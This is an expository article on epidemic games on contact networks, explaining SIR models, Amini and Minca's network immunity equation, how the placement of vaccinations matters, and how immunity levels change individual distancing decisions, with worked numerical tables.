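# Network immunity and the choice to keep contacts in epidemic games

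## Epidemics, contact networks and games: the background

An epidemic game is a mathematical model in which people choose how to behave while an infection spreads, and their choices affect how far it spreads. For example, Anna normally has dinner with friends four evenings a week, but cuts this to one when a respiratory infection reaches her town. Some months later, most of her friends have been vaccinated, while her own age group is still waiting, and she has to decide whether to go back to four evenings. A vaccinated friend is less likely to infect her, but her friends may now be seeing far more people than before. When her own turn for the vaccine comes, she will have to judge how much it would benefit her when so many people in town are already vaccinated.

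Working this out takes some epidemiology, to estimate Anna's risk, and some game theory, because her risk depends on what other people do and theirs depends a little on what she does.

### How an epidemic grows and ends

The standard model of an epidemic goes back to two researchers in Edinburgh, Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*. Its simplest version divides the population into people who are susceptible (they can still catch the infection), people who are infectious, and people who are "removed", meaning that they have recovered with immunity or have died. Epidemiologists call it the SIR model, after the initials. With S, I and R for the three shares of the population, and in the notation of Proverbio, Tessarin and Giordano (2025), in *Recent trends in socio-epidemic modelling*, the equations are:

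dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The contagion rate β combines how often people meet with how easily a meeting passes on the infection. The recovery rate γ is the rate at which infectious people stop being infectious, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average if time is measured in days. New infections occur at a rate proportional to the product SI because everybody in the model mixes with everybody else, so the infection spreads faster when there are more infectious people and more susceptible people for them to meet.

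The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of people one infectious person infects when everyone else is susceptible. When only a share S of the population is susceptible, that person infects an average of R₀ × S others. This is the effective reproduction number. Cases rise while it is above one and fall when it is below one, so the turning point comes when S has dropped to 1/R₀ and a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune. This share is the herd immunity threshold. In *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R*, Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues (2021) calculate a threshold of 50% for an R₀ of 2 and 67% for an R₀ of 3, which was roughly the value for COVID-19.

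An epidemic that nobody tries to stop does not halt at the threshold. Many people are still infectious at that moment, and each of them goes on to infect somewhat fewer than one other person, which is still more than none. The share P of the population that catches the infection in the end solves the "final size equation":

P = 1 − e^(−R₀P)

For an R₀ of 2, the solution is about 80%, which is 30 percentage points above the threshold. Kermack and McKendrick had already found this overshoot for small epidemics, which leave the susceptible population about as far below the threshold as it was above it at the start. They had also settled an open question by showing that an epidemic can end before it runs out of people to infect. With an R₀ of 2, about one person in five escapes infection without a vaccine, because the chains of infection die out before reaching them.

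These figures assume a population in which everyone is alike. If some people have many more contacts than others, those with the most contacts tend to be infected early, and their immunity then prevents more of the later spread than the average person's would. In one toy model of COVID-19 that Vegvari and colleagues cite, differences in age and social contact lowered the threshold to 43%, almost a third below the figure for a uniform population. Another estimate, which assumed more extreme differences, was as low as 20% for some populations.

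R₀ depends on how people live and whom they meet as well as on the virus, and people change their behaviour when they are afraid. Modellers first accounted for this by adjusting the equations. In an early model described by Proverbio and colleagues, Capasso and Serio replaced the term βI with a curve that flattens, or even falls, as infections rise and people grow more cautious. Such a curve can fit the course of an epidemic well, but it helps little with Anna's problem because it doesn't represent what she gains from a dinner or what she would lose by falling ill.

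Epidemic games are meant to derive the caution from those gains and losses. Economists began to build these models in the 1990s, largely with AIDS in mind. In *Nash SIR*, McAdams (2020) lists Geoffard and Philipson (1996) and Kremer (1996) among the notable examples. Games about vaccination followed in the 2000s and games about social distancing from about 2010, and the COVID-19 pandemic led to a lot of new work in 2020.

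### Contact networks

In the SIR equations, Anna is equally likely to meet anyone in town. In reality she meets particular people. A contact network represents each person as a point and each potential contact between two people as an edge. The people connected to Anna by an edge are her neighbours, wherever they live, and the number of her edges is her degree.

Nobody has a full map of a town's contacts, so theorists often fix only the degrees and leave the rest to chance. The usual way to do this is the configuration model, which Janson, Luczak and Windridge (2013), in *Law of large numbers for the SIR epidemic on a random graph*, credit to the mathematician Béla Bollobás. Every person receives as many half-edges, or loose ends, as their degree. A random draw then joins the loose ends in pairs, and each pair becomes an edge. (The draw can join a person to themselves, or join the same two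 people twice. Mathematicians usually prove their results with these oddities allowed and then show that the results survive without them.)

In a network built this way, a person with ten loose ends is five times as likely to be at the far end of a given edge as a person with two, so Anna's neighbours have, on average, more contacts than the average person in town. The further spread of an epidemic depends on how many edges a neighbour has besides the one that leads back to Anna. The standard name for this number is the excess degree, used in Mark Newman's review *The structure and function of complex networks* (2003).

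Both effects appear in the reproduction number for the network. Write pₖ for the share of people with degree k, and T for the chance that an infected person passes the infection along a given edge before recovering. If everyone is susceptible at the start, the formula of Janson and colleagues becomes:

R₀ = T × Σ k(k − 1)pₖ / Σ k pₖ

The factor k is there because people with many contacts turn up more often as neighbours, and the factor k − 1 because passing the infection back to the person it came from causes no new case. Suppose that T is 0.15. In a town where everyone has six contacts, R₀ is 0.15 × 5, or 0.75, and an outbreak dies out. In a second town, half the people have two contacts and half have ten. The average is again six, but R₀ is about 1.15. Janson and colleagues proved that, in large networks, a few initial cases lead to only a small number of infections if R₀ is below one,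 but have a real chance of starting a large outbreak if it is above one.

The configuration model leaves out clustering, an important feature of real contacts. Vegvari and colleagues point out that people's contacts cluster through households, workplaces and schools. Two of Anna's friends probably know each other, but in a large random network they almost certainly would not. Leaving out clustering keeps the mathematics manageable. Amini and Minca (2020) use this kind of network for their distancing game in *Epidemic Spreading and Equilibrium Social Distancing in Heterogeneous Networks*. The game depends on "network immunity", the probability that a neighbour of a randomly chosen susceptible person escapes infection during the epidemic.

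### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

In economics, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. Anna's might be the pleasure she gets from her dinners, minus the chance that she catches the infection multiplied by the harm it would do her. Her best response is the action that gives her the highest payoff, given what everyone else does. A combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium when every player's action is a best response to the others' actions, so that nobody could do better by changing only their own.

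Jackson and Zenou (2012), in *Games on Networks*, set out the basic network game, in which a player's payoff depends on her own action and those of her direct neighbours. In an epidemic, her payoff also depends on people she has never met, because whether a friend is infectious on Thursday depends on whom the friend saw on Monday, and on whom those people had seen before that. She has to decide without knowing much about these people. Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues (2006), in *Network Games*, argue that people usually face this kind of uncertainty: someone deciding whether to get a vaccine may have a fair idea of how many people they will meet over the year, but not of who those people will be.

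An externality is an effect of one person's choice on other people's payoffs. If Anna catches the infection at dinner and gives it to a colleague, the colleague bears the harm, and a purely self-interested Anna ignores that harm when deciding whether to go. Externalities can also be good, as when her vaccination protects the colleague. Because of externalities, people in a Nash equilibrium may each be doing the best they can for themselves and still all be worse off than if they had agreed on something else.

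### Strategic complements and substitutes

An externality describes whether other people's choices raise or lower Anna's payoff. To predict her behaviour, however, one needs to know whether their choices make her own action more or less worthwhile. The economists Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer introduced the terms "strategic complements" and "strategic substitutes" in 1985, in a study of firms that compete in more than one market. Two choices are strategic complements if more of one raises the gain from more of the other, and strategic substitutes if it lowers that gain.

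The formal definition, which Jackson and Zenou give, compares two differences. Let u(a, b) be Anna's payoff when she does a and the other person does b. The choices are complements if

u(high, high) − u(low, high) ≥ u(high, low) − u(low, low)

The left side is Anna's gain from moving from the low to the high action when the other person's action is high, and the right side is her gain from the same move when the other person's action is low. Economists call this property increasing differences. If the inequality is reversed, the property is called decreasing differences and the choices are substitutes.

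Two small games show the contrast. In the first, Anna and her friend Ben each decide whether to install a messaging app. Installing it costs 0.4 in time and trouble, and it brings a benefit of 1, but only if the other has it too. These are Anna's payoffs:

| | Ben installs | Ben does not |
|---|---|---|
| Anna installs | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Anna does not | 0 | 0 |
| Anna's gain from installing | 0.6 | −0.4 |

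Installing loses Anna 0.4 if Ben doesn't install and gains her 0.6 if he does, so the two choices are complements. The game has two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomizes, one where both install and one where neither does. Both prefer the first, but if each expects the other not to install, neither has a reason to.

The second game is from Jackson and Zenou, with numbers added. Anna and Ben both want to read the same book, which is worth 1 to each of them and costs 0.4. Whoever buys it will lend it to the other.

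| | Ben buys | Ben does not |
|---|---|---|
| Anna buys | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Anna does not | 1 | 0 |
| Anna's gain from buying | −0.4 | 0.6 |

Here the same two gains are swapped. Anna gains 0.6 by buying if Ben does not buy, and loses 0.4 by buying if he does, so the choices are substitutes. In equilibrium (again leaving random choices aside), exactly one of them buys the book, and each would prefer that the other buy it.

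The two kinds of game also differ in whether people who keep adjusting to one another settle at an equilibrium. With complements, if everyone starts from the highest action and repeatedly switches to a best response, they move down to the highest equilibrium and stay there. If they start from the lowest action, they move up to the lowest equilibrium. With substitutes, they may never settle. If Anna and Ben both own the book, each will regret it, and if neither buys it next time, both will regret that too. They may keep alternating as long as they choose at the same time.

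Ben's action never hurts Anna in either table, and in each it sometimes helps her. Both games therefore have positive externalities, although one is a game of complements and the other a game of substitutes. Positive externalities and complements are easy to confuse, partly because they often occur together. In the model of network effects in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, for instance, a single assumption produces both. In the book game, however, Ben's action can help Anna and still make her do less.

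Whether two choices are complements or substitutes also depends on what counts as "more". Seeing more people is the same as distancing less, so a change that raises Anna's gain from contacts lowers her gain from distancing by the same amount. A complement of contacts is therefore a substitute for distancing. A claim that two choices are complements means little until we specify both choices and the direction of each.

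### Three pairs of choices

The two choices need not be of the same kind. One can ask how Ben's vaccination changes the value to Anna of an extra dinner just as well as how his buying a book changes the value of her buying one. Her situation contains three such pairs:

- **Others' protection and her contacts.** When more of the people around Anna are vaccinated or otherwise protected, does she gain more or less from an extra evening out?
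- **Others' contacts and her contacts.** When the people around her see more of each other, does she gain more or less from going out herself?
- **Others' protection and her protection.** When more of them are vaccinated, does she gain more or less from getting the vaccine too?

A vaccination campaign can change all of these within a few weeks. Anna's friends get the vaccine, some of them start going out more because of it, and she has to decide how often to go out and whether to get vaccinated herself. If she then sees more people, her behaviour alone does not reveal whether she is responding to her friends' protection or to their company. The answer for one pair also does not settle the answer for another. For other people's contacts and Anna's, it depends a good deal on whether an evening out is more fun, or more useful, when others are out as well. McAdams remarks that the standard distancing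 models rule out this possibility by assumption.

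## Network immunity: the share of healthy edges

To work out how Anna should respond to other people's protection, we need a measure of how well protected they are. The share of people who are vaccinated misses part of what keeps her safe. Her friend Ben may be unvaccinated and still pose no danger to her, because the people around him are vaccinated and the infection never reaches him. The share also counts a vaccinated person with no contacts, whose vaccination protects nobody else.

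Amini and Minca instead use network immunity, which is the probability x that a susceptible person's neighbour escapes infection during the epidemic. They also describe it as the expected share of all edges that are healthy. If x is 0.9, nine in ten of the edges that might bring Anna the infection lead to somebody who never catches it, whether because that person is vaccinated, immune from an earlier infection, isolated at home or lucky.

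### From one edge to an equation

An edge connects Anna and Ben, and the unit of time is the length of an infection. While Ben is infectious, contacts that would infect Anna occur along this edge at random moments, at an average rate β. (In the SIR equations, β covered all of a person's meetings, not just those along one edge.) The probability that no such contact occurs before Ben recovers is e^(−β).

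The edge therefore leaves Anna uninfected in two cases. Either Ben escapes the infection, which has probability x, or he catches it and happens not to pass it on, which has probability (1 − x)e^(−β). Call the total q:

q = x + (1 − x)e^(−β)

The next step is to find x itself by asking how Ben could escape. Suppose first that everyone has the same degree d, and that at the start a share α_R of the population is immune and a share α_S is susceptible. Ben escapes if he is already immune. He also escapes if he is susceptible and none of his other edges infects him. One of his d edges leads back to Anna, who is still susceptible and so can't have given him anything. That leaves d − 1 edges, and each of them fails to infect him with probability q. In a large random network Ben's other neighbours almost certainly have no short connection to one another, so their fates are independent and the probabilities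 multiply:

x = α_R + α_S × q^(d−1)

The unknown x appears on both sides of the equation because q contains it. Ben's other neighbours are in the same position as Ben, so their chance of escaping is also x. A value that satisfies such an equation is a fixed point.

When degrees differ, the right side becomes an average over the degrees Ben might have, weighted towards high degrees because Ben is a neighbour. Write λ for the average degree, μ_d for the share of susceptible people who have degree d, and r for the share of all loose ends that belong to people who are immune at the start. Then:

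x = r + α_S × Σ (d μ_d / λ) q^(d−1)

The factor d/λ is the weight. Amini and Minca's full equation also sums over types of people, such as age groups, and over activity levels. People who maintain less contact have a lower β. For someone in full isolation, β is zero, so q is one and that person is certain to escape infection.

Once x is known, Anna's own risk follows. If she has d edges, she catches the infection with probability

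1 − q^d

The exponent is now d because any of her neighbours could infect her.

If some people are infected at the start, the equation has exactly one solution between zero and one. The right side is above zero when x is zero and below one when x is one, and its graph bends upwards, so it crosses the line where both sides are equal only once. Amini and Minca prove that, as the network grows, the share of each group that escapes infection approaches the value given by this solution. Janson and colleagues had used a quantity closely related to q to follow an epidemic through time. In their model, each edge of a susceptible person has probability θ of not having transmitted the infection to them by time t, so a person with k edges is still susceptible with probability θ^k. Amini and Minca do not track the epidemic over time, but they allow people to differ in type and in how active they are.

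### A network with ten contacts each

For their numerical illustrations, Amini and Minca use a network in which everyone has ten edges and β is 0.4. At the start 5% of people are infected, and nobody is immune. Since e^(−0.4) is about 0.67, an infected person infects any given active neighbour with probability 0.33. If a share g of the susceptible people isolate completely, the equation becomes:

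x = 0.95 × [g + (1 − g)(0.67 + 0.33x)⁹]

One can solve the equation by guessing x, calculating the right side, and using the result as the next guess. If nobody isolates, a natural first guess is 0.95, the chance that a neighbour was not infected at the start. The next values are 0.82, 0.54, 0.22, 0.07 and 0.03, where the sequence settles. Each step allows for chains of infection one link longer, so the sequence also shows how quickly a neighbour's chance of avoiding infection falls as the infection spreads from the initial cases.

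The same calculation for three levels of isolation gives:

| Share of susceptible people isolating | Network immunity, x | Infection risk of an active person | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03 | 98% | 2.82 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 74% | 1.41 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 28% | 0.56 |

An active person still has a 74% risk of infection when more than six in ten neighbours escape it, because an active person has ten edges. Each edge has only a 13% chance of bringing the infection (0.38 × 0.33), but the chance that none of the ten does is about one in four. At a network immunity of 0.90, the risk per edge falls to about 3%.

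In the last row, an active person still has a 28% risk even though the reproduction number is well below one, because there are many initial cases. About 15 percentage points of this risk come from neighbours who were infected at the start, and most of the rest comes from short chains of infection.

### Large and small beginnings

The theorem behind the table applies when the initial cases own a noticeable share of the edges. Chance then averages out, and in a large network the outcome is almost certain. Amini and Minca have a second theorem for outbreaks that begin with only a few cases. As in the result of Janson and colleagues, a large outbreak is then possible only if the reproduction number is above one. When everyone is active, this number is:

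R₀ = (1 − e^(−β)) × α_S × Σ d(d − 1)μ_d / λ

This is the earlier network formula, with 1 − e^(−β) as the chance of infection along an edge and a factor for the share of people who are susceptible. If half of the susceptible people isolate at random, the reproduction number halves, as in the table.

The threshold at R₀ = 1 follows from the fixed-point equation. When almost nobody is infected at the start, x = 1 is always a solution, because the disease cannot spread if every neighbour stays healthy. R₀ is the slope of the equation's right side at x = 1. A second solution, at a lower x, appears only when this slope is above one, and it is the network immunity in a large outbreak.

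If the ten-contact network with half the people isolating starts with a handful of cases instead of 5%, the solutions are 1 and about 0.69. At 0.69, an active person catches the infection with probability 66%. A result in *Graphs with specified degree distributions, simple epidemics and local vaccination strategies* (Britton, Janson and Martin-Löf, 2007) implies that this is also the probability that one infected active person, chosen at random, sets off a large outbreak. The two probabilities are equal because an infection is equally likely to travel along a chain of edges in either direction.

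### The same number of vaccinations, placed differently

Network immunity can differ a great deal between two populations with the same share of people immune. Return to the town in which half the people have two contacts and half have ten, and suppose that an infected person infects each neighbour with probability 0.2. There is enough vaccine for a quarter of the town. The vaccine works perfectly, everyone gets their dose before the outbreak, and the outbreak begins with a few cases. Amini and Minca's equations then give:

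| Who gets the doses | Reproduction number | Network immunity in a large outbreak | Risk of an unvaccinated person with ten contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.53 | 0.43 | 71% |
| Only people with two contacts | 1.52 | 0.45 | 69% |
| People chosen at random | 1.15 | 0.82 | 31% |
| People chosen through their edges | 0.93 | No large outbreak | Close to 0% |
| Only people with ten contacts | 0.78 | No large outbreak | Close to 0% |

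In four of the five rows, 25% of the town is immune when the outbreak begins. Giving the doses to people with two contacts has almost no effect, while giving them to people with ten contacts stops the epidemic. The difference comes from the term d(d − 1) in the reproduction number, where d is a person's number of contacts. An unvaccinated person with ten contacts adds 10 × 9 = 90 to the sum, while one with two contacts adds only 2 × 1 = 2. Amini and Minca suggest ranking groups by these contributions when a government wants to stop an epidemic at the lowest cost.

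However, a health authority rarely knows how many contacts each person has, so it usually cannot vaccinate by degree. It can instead choose people through their edges. In the version used for the table, the authority samples 5% of all edge ends at random and vaccinates the people attached to them. A person with d edges then gets a dose with probability 1 − 0.95^d, which is about 10% for someone with two contacts and 40% for someone with ten. Well-connected people are more likely to be chosen because they have more edge ends, so the authority doesn't need to count anyone's contacts.

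Edges are not easy to sample in practice either. Britton and colleagues also analyse "acquaintance vaccination", proposed by Cohen and colleagues, in which the authority picks people at random, asks each to name a friend, and vaccinates the friend. In a network with an average of six contacts, a moderate spread around that average and a 50% chance of infection along an edge, they find that random vaccination has to cover 67% of people to rule out a large outbreak, while acquaintance vaccination has to cover 56%. With a more unequal distribution of contacts and about the same average, random vaccination needs 75% and acquaintance vaccination 50%. Inequality in contacts thus raises the coverage needed with random vaccination but lowers it with acquaintance vaccination, which tends to reach the best-connected people.

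These results assume that the vaccine is fully protective and that friends accept it when somebody names them. Both assumptions are optimistic, but relaxing them would not change why an immune person with many edges raises network immunity more than one with few.

### Immunity from infection and immunity from vaccination

Immunity from an epidemic is also distributed unevenly, because the best-connected people tend to catch the infection early. Based on this effect alone, one would expect a past outbreak to protect the remaining susceptible people better than randomly vaccinating the same number of people would.

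*Strength and weakness of disease-induced herd immunity in networks* (Hiraoka, Ghadiri and colleagues, 2023) identifies an effect that works against this. Everyone who catches an infection catches it from a neighbour, so after an outbreak the immune people form a connected patch of the network. Many of their edges lead to other immune people, who don't need the protection. Fewer edges connect immune people to susceptible ones, so immune people make up a smaller share of a susceptible person's neighbours than of the whole network. If Anna escaped last winter's outbreak, that may well be because it never reached her circle, in which case most of her friends are still susceptible too.

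Hiraoka and colleagues compare the two kinds of immunity by removing all immune people from the network and measuring the largest connected group of susceptible people that remains. A new outbreak from a single case cannot grow beyond this group, however contagious the infection. In random networks where everyone has the same number of contacts, past infection leaves a larger group than random vaccination does, because the people it makes immune are clustered together and no better connected than anyone else. When the number of contacts follows a Poisson distribution, which is moderately spread out, the harm from clustering and the benefit of immunizing well-connected people cancel exactly. With a more unequal distribution, past infection protects better than random vaccination, though still less than it would if equally well-connected immune people were scattered across the network.

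Geography increases the patchiness, since people mostly meet others who live nearby. *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions Reshape Network Immunization Outcomes* (Balogh, Ódor and Karsai, 2026) found that the comparison between an epidemic and random vaccination then also depends on how many contacts people have. In one pair of simulations, people have six contacts on average, all within a fixed distance. With about 43% of people immune, the largest susceptible group contains 31% of the population after an epidemic and 14% after random vaccination, so vaccination is clearly better. With eleven contacts on average and the same share immune, the figures are 51% and 55%, so the order reverses. These are single runs, but averages over many runs show the same reversal. It doesn't occur in configuration-model networks, which have no geography. Balogh and colleagues attribute the reversal largely to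 the border between the immune and the susceptible, which grows quickly with the number of contacts in a spatial network.

Lockdowns reduce the number of contacts, so this result suggests that random vaccination becomes more protective relative to past infection while distancing measures are in force. Balogh and colleagues tested the idea on networks of travel between census tracts in each US state, comparing a week in April 2019 with a week in April 2020. In California, the average number of links per tract fell from 11.6 to 6.4, and vaccination replaced past infection as the better source of protection. The same reversal occurred in several other states. This evidence is weaker than the simulations because the networks depend on how much travel counts as a link, and for each state the researchers picked the cut-off that gave the strongest contrast between the two years. With a low, uniform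 cut-off, the reversal disappeared everywhere. The result makes it credible that a reversal could happen in a real population, but gives little indication of how common it would be.

The comparison also covers only the protection for people who are still susceptible. It leaves out the illness and deaths that occur as a population gains immunity through infection, so it does not support letting an epidemic spread unchecked.

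Amini and Minca's equation cannot account for this patchiness, because they fix who is immune and how many edges each person has before connecting the edges at random, which scatters the immune people across the network. This suits a random vaccination campaign. After a real outbreak, the equation would tend to overstate network immunity, because it would place next to Anna some immune people who are in fact next to one another.

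### Prevalence and the herd immunity threshold

Prevalence, the share of people infected at a given moment, is the figure Anna is most likely to see in the news. Network immunity covers the whole epidemic. In the ten-contact network, initial prevalence is 5% in all three rows of the table, while x ranges from 0.03 to 0.90. A neighbour who is healthy today but falls ill in three weeks counts as healthy in today's prevalence and as infected in x. When the epidemic is over, prevalence is zero in every case, including the one in which nearly everyone has been ill.

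The herd immunity threshold is also a single level of protection, whereas network immunity, x, has a value at every level. In the ten-contact network with 5% infected at the start, the reproduction number reaches one when about 65% of the susceptible people isolate. At that point, an active person's risk is still about 51%. Knowing that risk is more useful to someone deciding whether to go out during an outbreak than knowing that the threshold has been reached. Balogh and colleagues similarly object that the threshold cannot be used to compare vaccination strategies at any coverage below it, where most real epidemics leave a population.

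A threshold calculated without a network can also be too low. Hiraoka and colleagues simulated an epidemic with an R₀ of 3 in a population with the age structure and contact patterns of Finland. In a model with free mixing within age groups, the population reached the threshold when 54% had been infected, ranging from 10% of those over 75 to 74% of those aged 25 to 29. They then ran the epidemic on a network with the same contact data, stopped it at the same threshold, and reintroduced the infection. The sizeable outbreaks that followed infected another 2.8% of the population on average, and as much as 13.8% in networks with strong geographic structure.

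### What the equation leaves out

The simple form of the equation holds only if Ben's neighbours are independent of one another, but real contacts are clustered. If one neighbour catches the infection, the others probably will too, so multiplying their separate probabilities gives the wrong answer. Hiraoka and colleagues point out that such clusters are hard to avoid, because infection requires people to be physically close, and two people who are each close to a third are usually close to each other.

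Amini and Minca also have everyone choose an activity level at the start and keep it until the epidemic ends. They suggest that this period could be a day, a week or a month, after which people would choose again. But x describes the outcome after the chains of infection have ended, which took about five rounds of transmission in the ten-contact example. For most infections, that takes weeks, so the equation fits a decision for a season better than a decision for one evening. The infection rate along an edge depends only on the susceptible person's activity, so an infected person who stays home to protect others makes no difference in the model.

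The last simplification is that Amini and Minca's players know how contacts are distributed in the population, but not who their own neighbours are, so x is the same for everyone. But Anna knows her friends, and probably knows which of them are being careful. In the second row of the first table, where half of the susceptible people isolate, the average active person has a 74% risk. Anna's risk is zero if all ten of her contacts are isolating and about 94% if none of them are.

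## How immunity changes one person's decision

Anna can use network immunity to judge how likely each of her contacts is to stay healthy. To decide how often to go out, she also has to weigh how much she values her evenings out against the harm an infection would do. The distancing game of Amini and Minca combines all three in a single payoff.

### The payoff and the threshold loss

Each person picks an activity level s, from zero (full isolation) to a maximum that a government can lower. A higher level raises the payoff π_s but also the infection rate β_s along every edge. As before, a person avoids infection through any one edge with probability q_s = x + (1 − x)e^(−β_s), so someone with d edges catches the infection with probability 1 − q_s^d.

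An infected person falls seriously ill or dies with probability κ(x), the severity. The harm in that case is a loss ℓ, measured in the same units as the payoff from activity. The person's overall payoff is:

u_s(x) = π_s − ℓ × κ(x) × (1 − q_s^d)

People differ in ℓ, and each person knows only their own. In a large network, Anna's choice has almost no effect on x, so she can treat x as given.

Suppose she is choosing between level s and the next level up. The higher level adds π_(s+1) − π_s to her payoff from activity. It also adds to her infection risk, by the amount

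Δ_s(x) = q_s^d − q_(s+1)^d

She prefers the lower level if the expected harm from this extra risk, ℓ × κ(x) × Δ_s(x), exceeds the extra payoff. Dividing by κ(x) × Δ_s(x) gives the threshold loss:

ℓ_s(x) = (π_(s+1) − π_s) / (κ(x) × Δ_s(x))

People whose loss is above the threshold prefer the lower level, and people whose loss is below it prefer the higher one.

For the ten-contact network, Amini and Minca set κ(x) = 0.1/(1 + x)³. Losses follow the positive half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, so about two-thirds of people have a loss below 100 and about one in twenty has a loss above 200. Suppose that people can only isolate or live normally, and that normal life is worth 1 more than isolation. For the three values of x calculated earlier, the formula gives:

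| Network immunity, x | Infection risk if active | Severity, κ(x) | Threshold loss | Share preferring isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 98% | 9.2% | 11 | 91% |
| 0.62 | 74% | 2.4% | 57 | 57% |
| 0.90 | 28% | 1.5% | about 240 | 2% |

The last column shows what people would choose if they expected this level of immunity. Their choices would then change that level, but the table doesn't include this effect.

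### Immunity and contacts as complements

In the table, the threshold loss rises with x. Amini and Minca assume this holds for every pair of neighbouring activity levels (their assumption A2). The extra payoff in the numerator doesn't depend on x, so A2 means that κ(x) × Δ_s(x) falls as x rises.

This is the same as saying that immunity and contacts are strategic complements. Anna's gain from moving up one level is

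u_(s+1)(x) − u_s(x) = (π_(s+1) − π_s) − ℓ × κ(x) × Δ_s(x)

Only the last term contains x, so for anyone with a positive loss, the gain rises with x exactly when κ(x) × Δ_s(x) falls. This is the property of increasing differences, with other people's protection in place of the other player's action. A2 is therefore the assumption that others' protection encourages contacts, stated in terms of losses, rather than a technical condition that helps to prove it.

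When there are two contact levels, a fall in x lowers the threshold. People whose losses lie between the new threshold and the old one switch to the lower level, and nobody switches the other way. Amini and Minca therefore claim that more people distance when network immunity is lower.

With more levels, the claim follows from an argument in Lelarge (2012), *Coordination in Network Security Games*, about computer users who decide how much to spend on protection against malware. Let s be Anna's best level at some immunity, and let s′ be her best level at a higher immunity. Suppose s′ were lower than s. At the lower immunity, her gain from choosing s over s′ is zero or positive, because s is her best level there. Under A2 this gain is larger at the higher immunity, so it is positive there. But then s′ can't be her best level at the higher immunity. So a rise in immunity never lowers her best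 activity level.

For games with more than two levels, Amini and Minca also assume that the threshold losses fall from each level to the next (assumption A1). People with the largest losses then isolate, those with somewhat smaller losses choose level one, and so on up to full activity. A1 makes it easy to calculate how many people choose each level, but the argument above works without it.

### Fewer infected neighbours and emptier hospitals

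Immunity affects Anna's decision through both parts of the product κ(x) × Δ_s(x). When x is higher, fewer of her neighbours ever become infected, which changes the risk she takes on by being active. A smaller epidemic also leaves more beds and staff for each patient, so an infection is less likely to end badly. Amini and Minca use κ(x) to represent this second effect.

In their illustration, the second effect is larger. Between the first and last rows of the table, the infection risk of an active person falls by a factor of about 3.5 and the severity by a factor of more than six. Together, these reductions raise the threshold loss about 22-fold. But the balance between the two effects depends on the formula for κ(x), which would be much flatter for a health system with plenty of spare capacity.

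Other models also combine the two effects. In *Infection arbitrage* (2020), a person faces a moderate infection risk early in an epidemic and a greater one at its peak, when an infection also does more harm because medical resources are stretched. In the simulations in *Behavioral patterns and mean-field games in epidemiological models* (2025), the death rate rises once more than 15% of the population is infected at the same time. People who choose their contacts optimally cut them sharply when infections are high, so total deaths grow only slowly even when an overloaded health system is much deadlier.

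The death rate in those simulations depends on how many people are infected at once, which is a better measure of crowding than x. An epidemic that infects half the town in a month fills the hospital, while one that infects the same people over a year might not, even though x could be the same in both. Amini and Minca's κ(x) fits best when larger epidemics also have higher peaks.

### When people can only be more careful

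If the only alternative to normal life is full isolation, A2 holds whenever κ doesn't rise with x. An isolated person has no infection risk, so normal life adds the full risk, 1 − q^d. As x rises, q rises and this risk falls. The product of this risk and a severity that falls or stays constant therefore also falls.

Most people cannot isolate completely for a whole epidemic. Suppose that Anna has to go to work and is choosing between careful and normal contact with the same ten people. If a neighbour is infected, the edge to that neighbour leaves her uninfected with probability 0.8 when she is careful and 0.6 when she is not. Her extra risk from normal contact is then

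Δ(x) = (0.8 + 0.2x)^10 − (0.6 + 0.4x)^10

Both terms rise with x, so their difference can rise or fall. The table gives the difference at five levels of immunity. The last column multiplies it by Amini and Minca's κ(x) to show how many more people out of 10,000 would become seriously ill if all 10,000 chose normal contact instead of careful contact at that level of immunity.

| Network immunity, x | Risk if careful | Risk if normal | Extra risk | Extra serious cases per 10,000 |
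|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.3% | 99.4% | 10.1 points | 101 |
| 0.30 | 77.9% | 96.3% | 18.4 points | 84 |
| 0.65 | 51.6% | 77.9% | 26.3 points | 58 |
| 0.90 | 18.3% | 33.5% | 15.2 points | 22 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0 |

The extra risk rises with x from about 0.10 to a peak of about 0.26 near x = 0.65, then falls to zero. So if κ is constant, A2 fails for all x below about 0.65. In that range, more immunity makes caution more worthwhile, so others' protection and Anna's contacts are substitutes.

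Suppose κ stays constant, an infection would lower her payoff by 100 on average, and normal contact is worth 20 more to her than careful contact. She will be careful whenever the extra risk exceeds 20 percentage points, which happens when x is between about 0.35 and 0.85. If immunity falls from 0.90 to 0.60, she becomes careful, as the standard account predicts. If it falls further, to 0.20, she returns to normal contact, even though her risk of infection is higher than at either earlier level.

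Amini and Minca's κ(x) prevents this. It sets severity at 10% when x is zero but only about 2.2% when x is 0.65. This drop outweighs the rise in the extra risk, so the numbers in the last column fall from each row to the next and A2 holds. But the drop has to be steep. If the formula used the square of 1 + x instead of the cube, the number of extra serious cases would rise from 101 at x = 0 to 109 at x = 0.4 before falling.

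Lelarge found the same pattern in network security. In that model, computer users have ten neighbours on average, and an infected neighbour passes malware to an unprotected user with probability 0.5. If protection blocks this transmission completely, the incentive to buy it falls steadily as more users buy it. If protection only reduces the probability to 0.1, the incentive first rises and then falls as more users buy it. Full isolation is like the first kind of protection, and careful contact is like the second.

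A1 can fail for a related reason. If isolation is again one of Anna's options and x is zero, moving from isolation to careful contact adds 89 percentage points to her risk, while moving from careful to normal contact adds only 10. The thresholds are in the order A1 requires only if the second step is worth less than about 11% as much as the first. If both steps are worth the same, nobody chooses careful contact, because people with large losses isolate and everyone else lives normally.

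People who skip the middle option in this way choose between isolation and normal life, and a rise in immunity encourages them to keep their contacts. The reversal matters for people who cannot isolate, or who would find isolation so burdensome that they never consider it.

### Fatalism in theory

Fatalism here means keeping one's contacts because infection seems so likely anyway. Anna's return to normal contact at x = 0.20 is fatalistic in this sense, but it doesn't involve the resignation or bad reasoning that the word suggests in everyday speech. She can catch the infection only once in this model, and her risk is more than 80% even when she is careful, so much of her caution would be wasted. If immunity rises, she has a real chance of escaping infection, and that chance becomes worth protecting.

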